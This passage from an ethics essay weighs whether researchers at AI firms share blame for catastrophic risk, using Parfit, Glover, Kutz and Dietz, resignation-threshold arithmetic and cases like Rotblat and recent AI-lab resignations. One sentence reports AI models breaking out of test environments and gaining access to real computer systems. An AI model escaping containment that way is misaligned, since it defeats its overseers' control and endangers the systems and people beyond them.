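The trial gives no support to an executive who knows what his product will do and says that it also has good uses. It is more reassuring for ordinary employees, perhaps too reassuring. Weinbacher's lawyer pointed out that nobody had charged Sehm or another employee who said she had read about the gassing. If the test for guilt is influence over the whole supply, only a few people at the top of a large organisation can be guilty.

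The researcher should be careful about relying on Drosihn's acquittal. The trial report gives the Judge Advocate's advice but not the court's reasons, and the court may have doubted that Drosihn knew about the killings. Even if it acquitted him for lack of influence, his own work didn't kill people at Auschwitz. The researcher can't control her firm either, but she helps build the dangerous thing itself and can withdraw that help. The acquittal also doesn't show that Drosihn had no reason to resign, since a criminal court needs much stronger grounds to hang someone than an employee needs to quit.

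An equally important difference favours the researcher. Tesch and Weinbacher supplied gas to people who intended to murder with it and did. The researcher knows there is a 20% chance of a disaster, but her executives hope to avoid it. Imposing that risk may be gravely wrong, but it is a different wrong from helping with a deliberate massacre.

### Blaming people who work at AI companies

People who think AI could kill everyone disagree sharply about how to judge those who build it. Some say employees of the leading companies are taking part in what may become the greatest atrocity in history, and that their friends and the public should shame and shun them until they leave. One of them argued that nobody will believe warnings about extinction from people who still treat the industry's employees as respectable. He compared superintelligence, which could kill about 8 billion people, with tobacco,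 which kills about 8 million a year.

An Anthropic employee who works on making its models more capable replied that most people at AI companies are either ordinary people with a vague story about doing good or principled people trying hard to do it. The employee thought their own work reduced the risk of extinction on balance, but saw about a 25% chance that it was an immensely harmful mistake. They also said that most staff don't believe they are causing the harm their critics describe. Failing to think hard enough about the critics' arguments is a fault, but a very common one.

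A mistake about AI could do far more harm than one about tobacco, but someone who makes that mistake doesn't necessarily have a worse character than someone who sells cigarettes. The seller knows that cigarettes kill customers, while someone who works on AI may sincerely think that a catastrophe is very unlikely, and may have decent reasons.

Sincerity is not a complete defence. Another critic observed that if you work hard for a company that turns out to be a fraud, you have some responsibility to help its victims, even if you didn't know. AI researchers have more chance than most people to learn of the danger in their work, since some of their own chief executives have acknowledged it. A researcher who has never spent even a weekend studying the arguments, because she would rather not find out whether her work is dangerous, is at least negligent. Most people are never negligent on such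 a scale, but they also never take a job with so much power over others.

An employee who puts the risk at 20% has less of an excuse than a colleague who has never thought about it, but she is also more likely to be working to reduce it. It would be strange to blame her more than the colleague just for having thought about the risk. Blame should depend more on what she does with that knowledge, so a worried researcher who spends her days making the system more powerful is the most to blame.

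People also disagree about whether shaming works. Its supporters say that a decade of friendly persuasion hasn't slowed the companies down. Others want to condemn the work without calling the workers evil, because people who feel attacked stop listening. An OpenAI safety researcher said that comparisons with Nazis made him less willing to talk to the people who made them. We can't infer from one reaction how thousands of employees would respond. But shaming probably works best on people who already care what the critics think, and those may be the employees the critics most want to keep on the safety teams.

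## Does it matter that one person's refusal changes nothing?

An employee whom critics blame for working on a dangerous technology has a reply that doesn't depend on her motives or on what she knew. The disaster is just as likely if she leaves. In the four-firm example every researcher can truthfully say this, because the risk stays at 20% even if a whole firm closes. Her argument has three steps:

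1. If she refuses, the same people will face the same danger.
2. So refusing saves nobody.
3. If refusing saves nobody, she does nothing wrong by carrying on.

Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, calls an argument of this kind the inefficacy argument, but gives it the more careful conclusion that someone whose act makes no difference to the outcome has no reason *connected with the outcome* to refuse. She could still have another kind of reason, so step 3 needs its own defence.

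Accepting step 3 would also excuse a great many people. Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of an essay from 1975, starts with a scientist who takes a job improving chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that his country should not do this research, but says truthfully that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover thinks anyone who judges acts by their consequences will find this defence very hard to refute. But someone else is always willing to work as a hired killer or a police torturer, and few of us think that this excuses the person who takes the job.

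### Glover's bandits

Some people who say their part doesn't matter mean only that it is small. Glover thinks the scale of a problem often misleads them. If you can save one person from starving, that life is worth no less because there are millions you can't save.

Other contributions really are tiny. Glover imagines a hundred armed bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. The next week the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry as before, but because nobody can notice the loss of one bean, the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm" (Glover, quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013).

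Glover concludes that if a hundred acts together do noticeable harm, we should count each of them as doing a hundredth of it. He calls this the principle of divisibility, and applies it only where harm is a matter of degree. If you leave a heater on during a power shortage, the blackout may last a hundredth of a second longer for everyone, and more heaters mean a longer blackout. The principle doesn't apply to an election, because a candidate who gets 1,001 votes against 1,000 has won completely, and a voter who knows that his vote won't decide the result has no effect on it.

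The danger in the four-firm example works like an election, since it disappears only when the last firm stops. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, gives a reason not to divide the 200,000 expected deaths among the 2,000 researchers and hold each responsible for 100. He uses an example from Derek Parfit in which five people save 25 lives, although four would have been enough. If we credit each with five lives, the fifth person seems justified in staying with the group, even though he could have left and saved someone else, who now dies. Similarly, suppose a researcher could either resign or stay and fix a separate fault that would kill 50 people. If she went by her share of 100 deaths, she would resign, although resigning saves nobody and staying saves 50.

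### Parfit's torturers

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) has a crueller version of the bandits case. Each of a thousand torturers used to turn up the current on his own victim a thousand times. Now each presses a button that turns up the current on all thousand victims by one step. The victims end up in the same agony, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit wrote that if we can't condemn the torturers for what each one does, "we must appeal to what the torturers together do" (quoted in New Statesman). On this view, an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm.

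Petersson (2004) argues in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* that when we call an act wrong because of its effects, we need not mean the effects of that act alone. So it need not be contradictory to say that an act with no bad effects of its own is wrong because of its effects.

Parfit (1988) gave up the appeal to sets in *What We Together Do*, a rough draft, where he says that "the mistake was mine" and that we can always explain what is wrong by looking at single acts. One reason he gives is a case in which a torturer's nephew visits while the torturers are on holiday, and his uncle offers him a turn at the button. Lightning has short-circuited the machines, so they are already half on. If other torturers had pressed their buttons, the nephew would be joining a group, but since it was lightning, he acts alone. The victims suffer the same either way, and Parfit thinks pressing the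 button is equally wrong, so the wrong can't consist in belonging to a set of torturers. Parfit thinks the nephew makes each victim's pain very slightly worse, and that many slight harms add up to a serious one.

Philosophers disagree about whether pain can get worse without anyone noticing. The researcher's case is easier because she adds to a risk, which can rise without anyone feeling it. Shrader-Frechette (1987) argues that probabilistic risk assessment handles tiny effects on large numbers of people better than Parfit's framework does. If a disaster would kill a million people and one person's work raises its probability by 0.001 percentage points, none of them will notice the change, but it adds 10 expected deaths.

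That doesn't help when an act has no effect at all. Parfit discusses two men who shoot him at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. If neither knew about the other, each acted wrongly because he had reason to believe that he was killing someone. If they planned it together, each acted wrongly by agreeing to the plan, because agreeing made it likely that the other would shoot. But if they had no plan and each was certain that the other would fire anyway, neither shortens Parfit's life or expects to. Parfit says that whether they deserve blame then depends on why they fired.

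The researcher who is certain that all four firms will carry on is closest to the third pair of gunmen, so Parfit's later theory largely supports her. Under that theory, she might be blameworthy for helping to start the race, but not for the difference she makes by continuing.

### A firm that halts after 50 resignations

Few researchers can be certain that their own resignation will change nothing. Kagan argues that in most cases where many people together cause harm, each person has a small chance of making a big difference. His example is a butcher who orders another 25 chickens for every 25 he sells. A customer who knows nothing about the day's sales has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an extra order. That order makes 25 more chickens suffer, so each purchase causes one chicken's worth of suffering on average.

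Suppose that one of the four firms will halt for good if at least 50 of its 500 researchers resign this month, and that this would lower the risk from 20% to 19%, saving 10,000 people in expectation. (In the original example, halting would save nobody, however many researchers resigned.) The researcher makes a difference only if exactly 49 others resign. If fewer do, the firm carries on whatever she decides, and if more do, it halts without her.

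It doesn't matter when she resigns. If 60 people leave, even the fiftieth could have stayed without changing the result. If exactly 50 leave, the firm would have carried on if any one of them had stayed, including the first to leave.

If the researcher has no idea how many of her colleagues will resign, she might treat every number from 0 to 499 as equally likely. She then has a 1 in 500 chance of making the difference, and her resignation saves 10,000 ÷ 500 = 20 lives in expectation. That is a strong reason to resign, even though she will almost certainly change nothing.

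In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) argues that people usually know too much to reason like this. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of each month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. The average effect of a large enough jump in sales might be large, but a customer who knows these facts also knows that one more purchase will almost certainly change nothing. Budolfson thinks many real markets also have enough slack to absorb one person's choice.

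The same is true of the firm if the researcher knows roughly how its staff feel. The table assumes that each of her 499 colleagues decides independently.

| What she believes about her colleagues | Chance that exactly 49 resign | Expected lives she saves by resigning |
|---|---|---|
| Every number from 0 to 499 is equally likely | 1 in 500 | 20 |
| Each has a 1% chance of resigning | practically zero | practically zero |
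| Each has a 5% chance | about 4 in a million | 0.04 |
| Each has a 10% chance | about 5.9% | about 590 |
| Each has a 20% chance | practically zero | practically zero |

Budolfson is right that she can't just assume a 1 in 500 chance that her resignation will decide whether the firm halts. But knowing more about how many colleagues are likely to leave can also strengthen her reason to resign. If the likely number is about 50, her resignation is nearly thirty times as likely to be decisive as it was when she knew nothing. If it is 20% of them, her resignation is pointless, because around 100 others will go and the firm will halt anyway.

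She will rarely know the mood of the staff this precisely. If she thinks there is a one in four chance that the 10% estimate is right, and otherwise expects to make no difference, resigning still saves about 150 lives in expectation. Colleagues also influence each other. Glover calls this kind of self-reinforcing effect a spiral. For example, a small party that wins more votes looks more electable and so wins still more. A researcher who resigns when only 20 others have gone can't halt the firm by herself, but she might encourage several hesitant colleagues to resign too.

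Kagan accepts an exception to his argument. If someone proves to you that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens today, you know that your purchase won't cause an extra order, and the expected harm to chickens no longer gives you a reason to abstain. So his reply doesn't work against a researcher who knows that her refusal will change nothing, but it does show that she needs good evidence to claim this.

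Julia Nefsky, another philosopher, attacks a different part of Kagan's argument. Kagan claims that every case of this sort has a threshold, even the torturers' case. Before anyone turns up the current, the victim says he isn't in pain, and after a thousand steps he says he is. Kagan argues that if no single step changed how the victim felt, his answer could never have changed. So at least one step must make a difference he can feel, and any torturer might be the one who causes it.

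Nefsky objects, roughly, that pain is vague in the way baldness is. A man can go bald even though no single hair's loss makes him bald. Similarly, a victim who is asked whether he feels worse has to start answering "yes" at some point, but he need not start feeling worse at that point. If she is right, some collective harms have no threshold for anyone to cross.

A firm might be like this too. Its managers may not have a number such as 50 in mind, and it may slide from busy to struggling without any one departure causing the change. Nefsky has also argued that a person can *help* to bring something about without making a difference to whether it happens, as long as the outcome isn't yet settled. This would give the researcher a reason to resign while the firm might still halt, even if she couldn't identify any single resignation that would make it do so. She would have no such reason once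 it was settled that the firm would carry on.

### Adding nothing and being replaced

Glover distinguishes "my work adds nothing" from "someone else would do it", two excuses that sound alike but need different answers.

Suppose the firm has more researchers than it can use. If one of them left and nobody replaced her, the system would be ready on the same day and would be just as dangerous, so her work adds nothing. Now suppose instead that she designs a component that the system can't run without. Her work clearly adds to the danger, but she is replaceable, because the firm would hire another engineer to design the component if she resigned.

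The excuses "I would be replaced" and "my work adds nothing" are evidence against each other. If a firm would pay to replace an employee, its managers presumably think her work adds something.

The researcher can answer the first excuse by checking whether it's true. Parfit describes a cart that carries drinking water to wounded men in a desert. An extra pint gives each man one more drop if the cart has room, but spills onto the ground and helps nobody if the cart is full. The sums about the 50 resignations are one way to work out which case she is in. If her work adds nothing, like the spilled pint, she isn't making anyone less safe, and any remaining objection must be to her joining in at all.

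The second excuse, that someone else would have done it, fails even if it is true. A hired killer may be right that a rival would have taken the contract, but he still killed the victim, who had a right that *he* not do it. McMahan's soldier with a ready replacement has no better excuse. The engineer who designs the dangerous component has likewise done that work herself, even if other applicants would have done it.

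The excuse is also rarely quite true. Suppose, unlike in the four-firm example, that each engineer's work adds 10 expected deaths a year. If one of them resigns, her job stays vacant for three months, and her successor is 80% as productive. In the first year the successor adds 0.75 × 8 = 6 expected deaths instead of her 10, so her resignation saves four people in expectation. After that it saves two a year. But her successor could be more productive than she was, like the rival George faced in Williams's example. If the successor is 20% more productive, the vacancy still saves one person in expectation in the first year, but from then on her resignation leads to two more expected deaths a year.

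Glover adds several side effects that a simple comparison with the next applicant leaves out. A scientist who turns down the weapons job can look for more useful research, while whoever takes it instead may not have wanted to do anything useful. If he refuses on principle, colleagues who respect him may think less of the work, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and works as slowly as he can without being dismissed, he has to deceive people every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life. He may also come to despise himself, even if he still thinks his reasons were good.

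Glover admits that these considerations don't always favour refusing. Someone with a large family, no influence among scientists and hardly any chance of another job might do more good overall by taking the post. So side effects can't rule out replaceability as an excuse in every case. Anyone who thinks the hired killer acts wrongly even when the side effects are good has to base that judgment on what he does to his victim.

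### Kutz and the Dresden bombers

Christopher Kutz, whose political defence of soldiers McMahan called alchemy, has a stricter theory of what people owe for the wrongs they join in. His book *Complicity* (2000) discusses people whose participation makes no difference. One of its main cases is the bombing of Dresden in February 1945, when British and American planes started a firestorm that killed tens of thousands of people. More than a thousand planes took part, and many crews bombed a city that was already burning. If any one plane had stayed behind, roughly the same number of people would have died.

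Each airman could say that the deaths had nothing to do with him because his own contribution made no difference. If that excuse is valid for all of them, nobody is accountable for destroying the city. Kutz replies that a person is accountable for what a group does if he intentionally takes part in it, whether or not his own contribution makes a difference.

In Kutz's sense, people take part intentionally when they do something *as their part* in what the group is doing together. An airman can do this without wanting the result. A navigator who hates the raid still takes part when he plots a course to Dresden because that is his job. A farmer who happens to light a bonfire outside the city on the same night adds some heat to the air over Dresden, but he isn't taking part.

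If the navigator is accountable, a survivor can rightly hold the raid against him and expect an answer from him, but he isn't necessarily guilty of every death. What he deserves from a court, or from his own conscience, is a separate question, and the answer can depend on his role and on what would have happened to him if he had refused.

Kutz's theory explains what is wrong with Parfit's third pair of gunmen only if they are acting together. If each fires for private reasons, neither has joined the other. The theory also can't explain why the torturer's nephew acts wrongly when no other person is involved, only lightning. But the nephew makes his victims worse off, so we don't need a theory of joining in to condemn him. Kutz's theory is most useful for the late crews over Dresden, because they joined in the bombing even though their part in it changed nothing.

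Budolfson thinks that many people in collective cases have no effect, but he accepts that someone who joins a group assault violates the victim's rights, even if the victim would have suffered just as much without him. He is more doubtful about shoppers. He argues that if buying one factory-farmed chicken doesn't change the farm's income, the shopper doesn't benefit the farm, so it is hard to see how she supports its cruelty. A researcher employed by a firm can't easily use this defence, because her daily work helps to make the product, whereas the shopper buys something already made.

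The airmen set out to burn a city, while the researcher intentionally joins in building a system that puts a million people at a 20% risk. If imposing that risk is wrong, she is accountable for it under Kutz's theory, even if the firm finishes the system and nobody is hurt.

The theory covers a lot of people, including a payroll clerk who does her job as part of the firm's work and a safety researcher who joined only to reduce the danger. Kutz can reply that some roles are much closer than others to the wrong itself. A person who has to answer for something may also have a good answer. The safety researcher can tell the people at risk that she made them safer, while a colleague who only made the system more powerful has to tell them that it would have happened anyway.

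### Clean hands

One objection to Kutz is that his theory gives people a reason to protect their own moral record but does nothing for the victims. If a navigator had refused to fly to Dresden, he could have told himself that he had no part in the bombing, but the city would still have burned.

The objection assumes that the navigator's reason is about himself. He might be thinking about the people below and refuse because he has no right to do this *to them*. Similarly, someone who won't join a mob in beating a stranger may be thinking of the stranger rather than his own restraint. Most of us would want our neighbours to refuse to join an attack on us, even if the other attackers would hurt us just as badly without them.

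The objection is also weakest in the situation the no-difference argument describes. If the navigator's refusal changes nothing for the people of Dresden, it doesn't harm them either. He may suffer for keeping his hands clean, perhaps by going to prison, but nobody else is worse off.

It becomes a serious objection when staying would help someone. Suppose the navigator could steer his plane off course so that its bombs fell in an empty field, but his replacement's bombs would kill five people. If he refuses to fly, five people die so that he can avoid taking part in the raid. A researcher who could lower the risk by staying is in a similar position, and she can't justify leaving just by saying she would feel complicit.

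### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the American atomic bomb project at Los Alamos in early 1944. He thought Germany might build a bomb, and that only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using it. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up on building one. This removed his reason for being there, so he asked to leave and went back to Britain around the end of the year.

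After Rotblat left, the Americans tested an atomic bomb in July 1945 and destroyed two Japanese cities with atomic bombs in August. There is no sign that his absence delayed them. The case supports the no-difference argument on the question of whether one replaceable scientist can stop a large project by leaving.

But he also left quietly. Security officers suspected him of being a spy, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues his real reason for leaving, so they could hardly follow his example. The case is therefore very weak evidence of what an open refusal would have done, especially since many of the others had also joined out of fear of a German bomb.

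Rotblat moved into medical physics and spent much of the rest of his life campaigning against nuclear weapons. In 1957 he helped found the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War, and he shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the organisation in 1995. His resignation probably made him a more credible campaigner, one of the side effects Glover describes. It's hard to say how much the resignation mattered, because several physicists who stayed until the bomb was finished also became influential critics of nuclear weapons. We might never have heard of Rotblat if he had left and done nothing else.

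### Turner's ten people at Google

In early 2026 Alexander Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wanted Google to stop supplying American immigration agencies. He soon began trying to prevent a military contract as well, because he feared it would allow the Pentagon to use Google's AI for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He thought the company would not care much if a hundred ordinary research engineers quit, but would care more about losing ten people it could hardly replace. He thought even one person might be enough, and had in mind Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist.

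Turner's judgement is consistent with the earlier calculations. A firm can fill a hundred ordinary vacancies, at some cost, but it may not be able to replace the knowledge and reputation of a few leading scientists at any price. His judgement also suggests that an ordinary researcher may have more influence by persuading others than by leaving. Turner, for example, could ask for a lunch with Dean partly because he still worked at the company.

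About 250 employees signed a petition that Turner organised, and more than 600 later signed a letter to Google's chief executive. Dean and other Google researchers signed a court brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. The press reported that this made some officials more reluctant to rely on Google. In April the press reported that Google had signed the deal anyway, on terms that Turner considered toothless. He resigned, and knew of only one other person who left because of the deal.

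The outcome is some evidence that hundreds of signatures are not enough when few of the signers are prepared to leave. We can't tell from it whether Turner was right about the ten, because no such group threatened to leave. Turner inferred from the weakness of the contract that Dean hadn't threatened to leave either, but he couldn't know what Dean had said in private.

Ten might not be enough. Turner himself worried that managers could break up a group by offering its most valuable members large bonuses to stay, which would make the others less sure that leaving would achieve anything. The people with the most influence over a firm are those who are hard to replace, and they are also the ones it has the most reason to pay to stay.

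### Coxon resigns in public

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, was much easier to replace than Dean. According to Mint, he had worked there for only four months and left two months before he would have received any of his shares. In posts that NDTV reproduces, he addressed the no-difference argument by asking researchers at the laboratories whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to call for different conditions.

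Within days Coxon had a huge audience, Evan Hubinger's public agreement and Senator Sanders's promise of a bill, and that month the heads of the largest laboratories voiced similar worries. But Coxon shouldn't get all the credit, because politicians and executives had plenty of other reasons to speak. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both already announced that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems. The United Nations human rights chief was also calling for guarantees of safety in the week Coxon left. Sanders's promised bill was still far from becoming law, and NDTV thought the resignation would not slow the race by itself.

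Coxon showed that someone can be replaceable as an engineer but not as a witness. Anthropic could hire someone else to do his research, but the new employee wouldn't tell 100 million people Coxon's reasons for leaving. His influence came almost entirely from what he said. If he had resigned in silence, as Rotblat did, he would have left the same vacancy, but few people outside the company would have known why.

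Speaking out has limits too. Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but was worried about what it might do as pressure increased. He was therefore offering his judgement rather than evidence of misconduct, and people took it seriously largely because of where he had worked and what he had given up. The next researcher to resign with the same warning will probably get less attention, unless she has something new to report.

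## If everyone ought to stop, ought I to stop?

A researcher who resigns does alone what she thinks all four firms should do together. She might argue, "We ought to stop, and I am one of us, so I ought to stop." That argument is invalid. Suppose a line of cars is going too fast in fog. The drivers ought to slow down, but a driver in the middle who brakes hard while the others keep going will cause a crash.

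### From "we ought" to "I ought"

In *What We Together Ought to Do*, Dietz (2016) calls the claim that if we together ought to do something, each of us ought to do our part, the Simple Principle. Jedenheim Edling states a weaker version, on which each member has at least a reason to do her part.

Dietz objects that doing your part may be pointless if nobody else does theirs. If you and a friend ought to paint a house together and your job is to mix the paints, you have no reason to mix them once your friend has abandoned the project. Doing your part may also be disastrous. In an example Dietz adapts from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, a million lives are in danger and two people must each choose A or B. If both choose B, everyone lives. If both choose A, 100 people live. If they choose differently, everyone dies. The two ought to choose B together, but if one is certain to choose A, the other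 must choose A too.

In the original four-firm example, stopping alone is pointless in this sense but not disastrous. In the example with four unequal firms, firm A, the safest, would increase the danger by dropping out alone, so it is in much the same position as the people in Gibbard's example.

Dietz still thinks that "we ought to stop" is true. If two stubborn people both choose A, each does the best he can given the other's choice, but together they let nearly a million people die. Frank Jackson, who wrote about such cases in "Group Morality" (1987), says that someone has *done* something wrong here, unlike in a misfortune such as a flood. Similarly, four executives could have acted wrongly as a group even if none of them could have prevented the disaster alone.

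Jackson defends a narrower principle, that if a group act is right and the group actually performs it, each person's part in it is right too. Dietz thinks even this goes too far. Suppose you and I are about to rescue two strangers, and I learn that my own child is in danger somewhere else. The group may have most reason to save the strangers, but I ought to save my child. Dietz therefore claims only that I have a *reason* to do my part, provided that we will succeed if I do it.

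If a life depends on my part, I already have my own reason to save it, and I can't count that life a second time just because you and I would be saving it together. Dietz argues that a group's general reasons to do good may therefore never change what one member ought to do. Other collective reasons can, and a reason not to harm people is plausibly one of them. So the researcher gets little support from the argument that together we could save 200,000 people. A better argument is that together we are endangering a million, and that she has a reason not to do her part in that.

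### Professor Procrastinate

Under Jackson's principle, a person's duty depends on what other people will in fact do. A related dispute is about whether it also depends on what she herself will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) gives the standard example. A student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper before a job talk. If Procrastinate agrees and reviews it, the student will get a first-rate job. If she declines, the student will ask someone else and get a second-rate job. If she agrees and then doesn't review it, the student will get no job. Procrastinate could review the paper, but if she agrees to, she won't.

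*Possibilists* say she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best thing she can do. *Actualists* say she ought to decline, because of what would actually happen if she agreed.

Jackson and his co-author Robert Pargetter, who are actualists, accept both that Procrastinate ought to decline and that she ought to agree and then do the work. This looks like a contradiction. In a passage reproduced in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), they reply that she can do everything she ought to do. If she agreed and did the work, it would no longer be true that she would neglect it, so it would no longer be true that she ought to decline. They need this reply because they hold, in *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986), that no ethical theory should make it impossible for someone to do everything she ought to do.

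Suppose the researcher could stay and do safety work that saves 100 people in expectation, or resign and save nobody. But if she stays, she will give in to her managers and do work that causes 100 deaths. Actualists would tell her to resign, while possibilists would tell her to stay and do the safety work. The people at risk should prefer the actualist advice if she really would give in. But she should first try to keep herself from giving in, for example by agreeing with a friend on what would make her leave.

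The researcher can't stop a rival firm just by deciding that it should stop, whereas Procrastinate can review the paper by deciding to. So even a possibilist can let her take the rivals' choices as given. An executive who says there is no point in halting because his own firm would start again within a year doesn't have this excuse, because he controls whether it restarts.

### What if everyone did that?

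Immanuel Kant thought we should act only on principles we could will everyone to follow. A researcher who helps build a dangerous technology because others will build it anyway can hardly want everyone to follow her principle, since the race would then never end. Under Kant's test, she therefore seems obliged to stop, whatever the others do.

But "do your part whatever the others do" is the rule that leads to disaster in Gibbard's example. The more careful principle "stop if enough others will, and otherwise do what best protects people" passes Kant's test at least as well, since everyone at the four firms would stop if they all followed it and knew that the others did. Kant's test rules out the conduct of an executive who wants everyone else to stop while his own firm carries on, but it doesn't settle what a sincere researcher should do when her rivals ignore it.

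Christopher Woodard takes a middle position. He thinks we can have *some* reason to do our part in the best joint plan even when others refuse to do theirs. He applies this to another of Bernard Williams's examples, in which Pedro will free 19 captives if Jim shoots one, and will otherwise kill all 20. Woodard says Jim has a reason to refuse, because in the best joint plan neither he nor Pedro shoots anyone.

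Dietz replies that Jim already has a reason not to kill people, whatever plan he belongs to. He also objects that if Woodard's reason grows with the number of lives at stake, it can become too strong. Even if it were only one-thousandth as strong as the group's reason, it would count for as much as 1,000 lives when a million are at stake, and it would favor choosing B and letting 100 people die for nothing. Woodard could cap its strength, but Dietz thinks any particular cap would be arbitrary.

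That objection is weaker in the original four-firm example, where stopping alone kills nobody. In that case, a weak reason to do what everyone ought to do could favour resigning, but a worker's need to support a family would easily outweigh it.

### Co-operating with whoever else is willing

Ordinary utilitarianism also has trouble with Gibbard's example. If both people choose A, each has done the best he could given what the other did, so neither has acted wrongly by utilitarian standards. In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980), Donald Regan proposed a version meant to avoid this problem. On this version, each person should join with whoever else is co-operating to produce the best outcome the co-operators can, given what the non-co-operators will do.

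To follow Regan's theory, the researcher would have to:

1. be willing to take part in a joint effort;
2. find out who else is willing;
3. predict what the others will do;
4. work out the best plan for the willing people;
5. do her part in that plan.

Suppose that 300 of the 2,000 researchers are willing to act together. They can't stop all four firms by resigning, but they might persuade a legislature to act if they testified together while still employed. If so, according to the theory, she should stay and testify, even though it would be best if everyone stopped work.

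Dietz objects that Regan can't fully explain what goes wrong when two unwilling people both choose A. Regan can say that they had the wrong attitude, but each made the right choice given what the other would do. This is a problem for a theory of wrongdoing, but less of a problem for someone looking for advice, because a person who turns to Regan's theory for advice is presumably willing to co-operate. Her harder task is to find out who else is willing, when her colleagues have good reason to keep quiet in front of their managers.

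### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the race as a "classic prisoner's dilemma", because it might be safer if everyone slowed down together, but a laboratory that slowed alone would risk losing. That description also fits an *assurance game*, in which each firm would stop if it were sure the others would too. Which game the firms are in depends on what each would do if all its rivals had already stopped.

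Suppose each firm earns $10 billion if all four carry on, $40 billion if it carries on alone, and nothing if it stops. There is a 20% chance of disaster if any firm carries on. The table shows a firm's expected profit, in billions of dollars, after subtracting 20% of what a disaster would cost its owners.

| What happens | A disaster costs the firm $100 billion | A disaster costs the firm $300 billion |
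|---|---|---|
| All four stop | 0 | 0 |
| It alone carries on | +20 | −20 |
| All four carry on | −10 | −50 |
| It alone stops | −20 | −60 |

Whether a disaster would cost it $100 billion or $300 billion, the firm would rather everyone stopped than everyone carried on, but it loses money by stopping alone. At $100 billion, it is in a prisoner's dilemma, because it would earn an extra $20 billion by breaking an agreement to stop. At $300 billion, it is in an assurance game and would keep the agreement out of self-interest. The switch happens at $200 billion, where 20% of the cost equals the $40 billion the firm could earn by carrying on alone.

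An executive who asks the government to restrain everyone could be in either game, since both kinds of firm prefer a general halt to a general race. In the prisoner's dilemma, the firms need a penalty of more than $20 billion for breaking a promise to stop, but in the assurance game they mainly need good evidence about each other. If the $300 billion firm thinks its rivals will either all stop or all carry on, it should stop when it puts the chance of their stopping above one in three.

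These sums show only which choice is profitable. Morally, a firm ought to stop in either game if its three rivals stop, because $20 billion doesn't justify 200,000 expected deaths. The games differ morally in how far a firm should trust the others. Suppose the four unequal firms promise to stop, and A, B and C keep their word. If D, the most dangerous firm, is in an assurance game, it will probably keep its word too. If it is in a prisoner's dilemma, it will carry on alone, and the risk will rise from 20% to 26%, which means 60,000 more expected deaths. So A may be right to stop on a promise alone in an assurance game, but it ought to insist on enforcement in a prisoner's dilemma.

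### Choices that go together

Some philosophers think a firm shouldn't always treat its rivals' choices as fixed. If two copies of the same computer program play a prisoner's dilemma, both will make the same choice, so each does better by co-operating. A firm whose rivals think much as it does might likewise choose as if it were choosing for all of them.

Carlsmith considers this argument in a footnote to his post about joining Anthropic, and thinks it gives the company no reason to shut down alone. Some companies in the race, and some that might enter it, talk as though they would go ahead whatever anyone else did. Their choices aren't correlated with Anthropic's, so Anthropic can't treat its own decision as a decision for them. He grants that a theory could require Anthropic to follow the policy these rivals would choose if they had better views, but he finds that approach less natural.

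He is right about the original four-firm example. If three firms think alike and the fourth will carry on regardless, the three can all stop and the risk will still be 20%.

In other cases, stopping can save lives even if one rival carries on. If each firm that left lowered the risk by one percentage point, three like-minded firms could save 30,000 people by stopping together. With the four unequal firms, the result depends on which one carries on. If only D does, 60,000 more people die in expectation than if all four race, but if only A does, 60,000 fewer die. So Carlsmith has to show both that some rivals would race regardless and that the companies whose choices do go together couldn't achieve enough without them. Regan would ask whether those companies could achieve enough on their own.

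The evidence about rivals has also changed since Carlsmith wrote in November 2025. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other in September 2026. Their endorsements make it less likely that all of Anthropic's main rivals would refuse even a co-ordinated plan, but don't show that they would stop if Anthropic did. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Huamani and Chan (2026) list competition at home and abroad, profit, and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles to a slowdown.

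Individual employees can reason about correlated choices too. One person who works on making Anthropic's models more capable wrote in an online discussion that they would probably quit for this kind of reason if large fractions of the staff at other laboratories felt the same way, but they didn't think enough people elsewhere made decisions that way.

Suppose that 80 researchers at one firm think exactly alike, and that the firm will halt if 50 resign. Each can reason that the other 79 are more than enough to halt it, so she may as well stay. If they all reason this way, nobody leaves. If a researcher instead expects the others to choose as she does, she will resign, and so will they. A critic would answer that her resignation doesn't *cause* theirs, and that if they have already made up their minds, she would lose her salary without changing the outcome. This dispute is deep, but she can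 avoid most of it by talking to the other 79.

### The duty to organise

Four strangers on a beach see a swimmer in trouble. There is a boat, but it takes all four to launch it. None of them has a duty to push it alone, but anyone who sits down because he can't move it by himself is behaving badly, since he ought to shout to the others.

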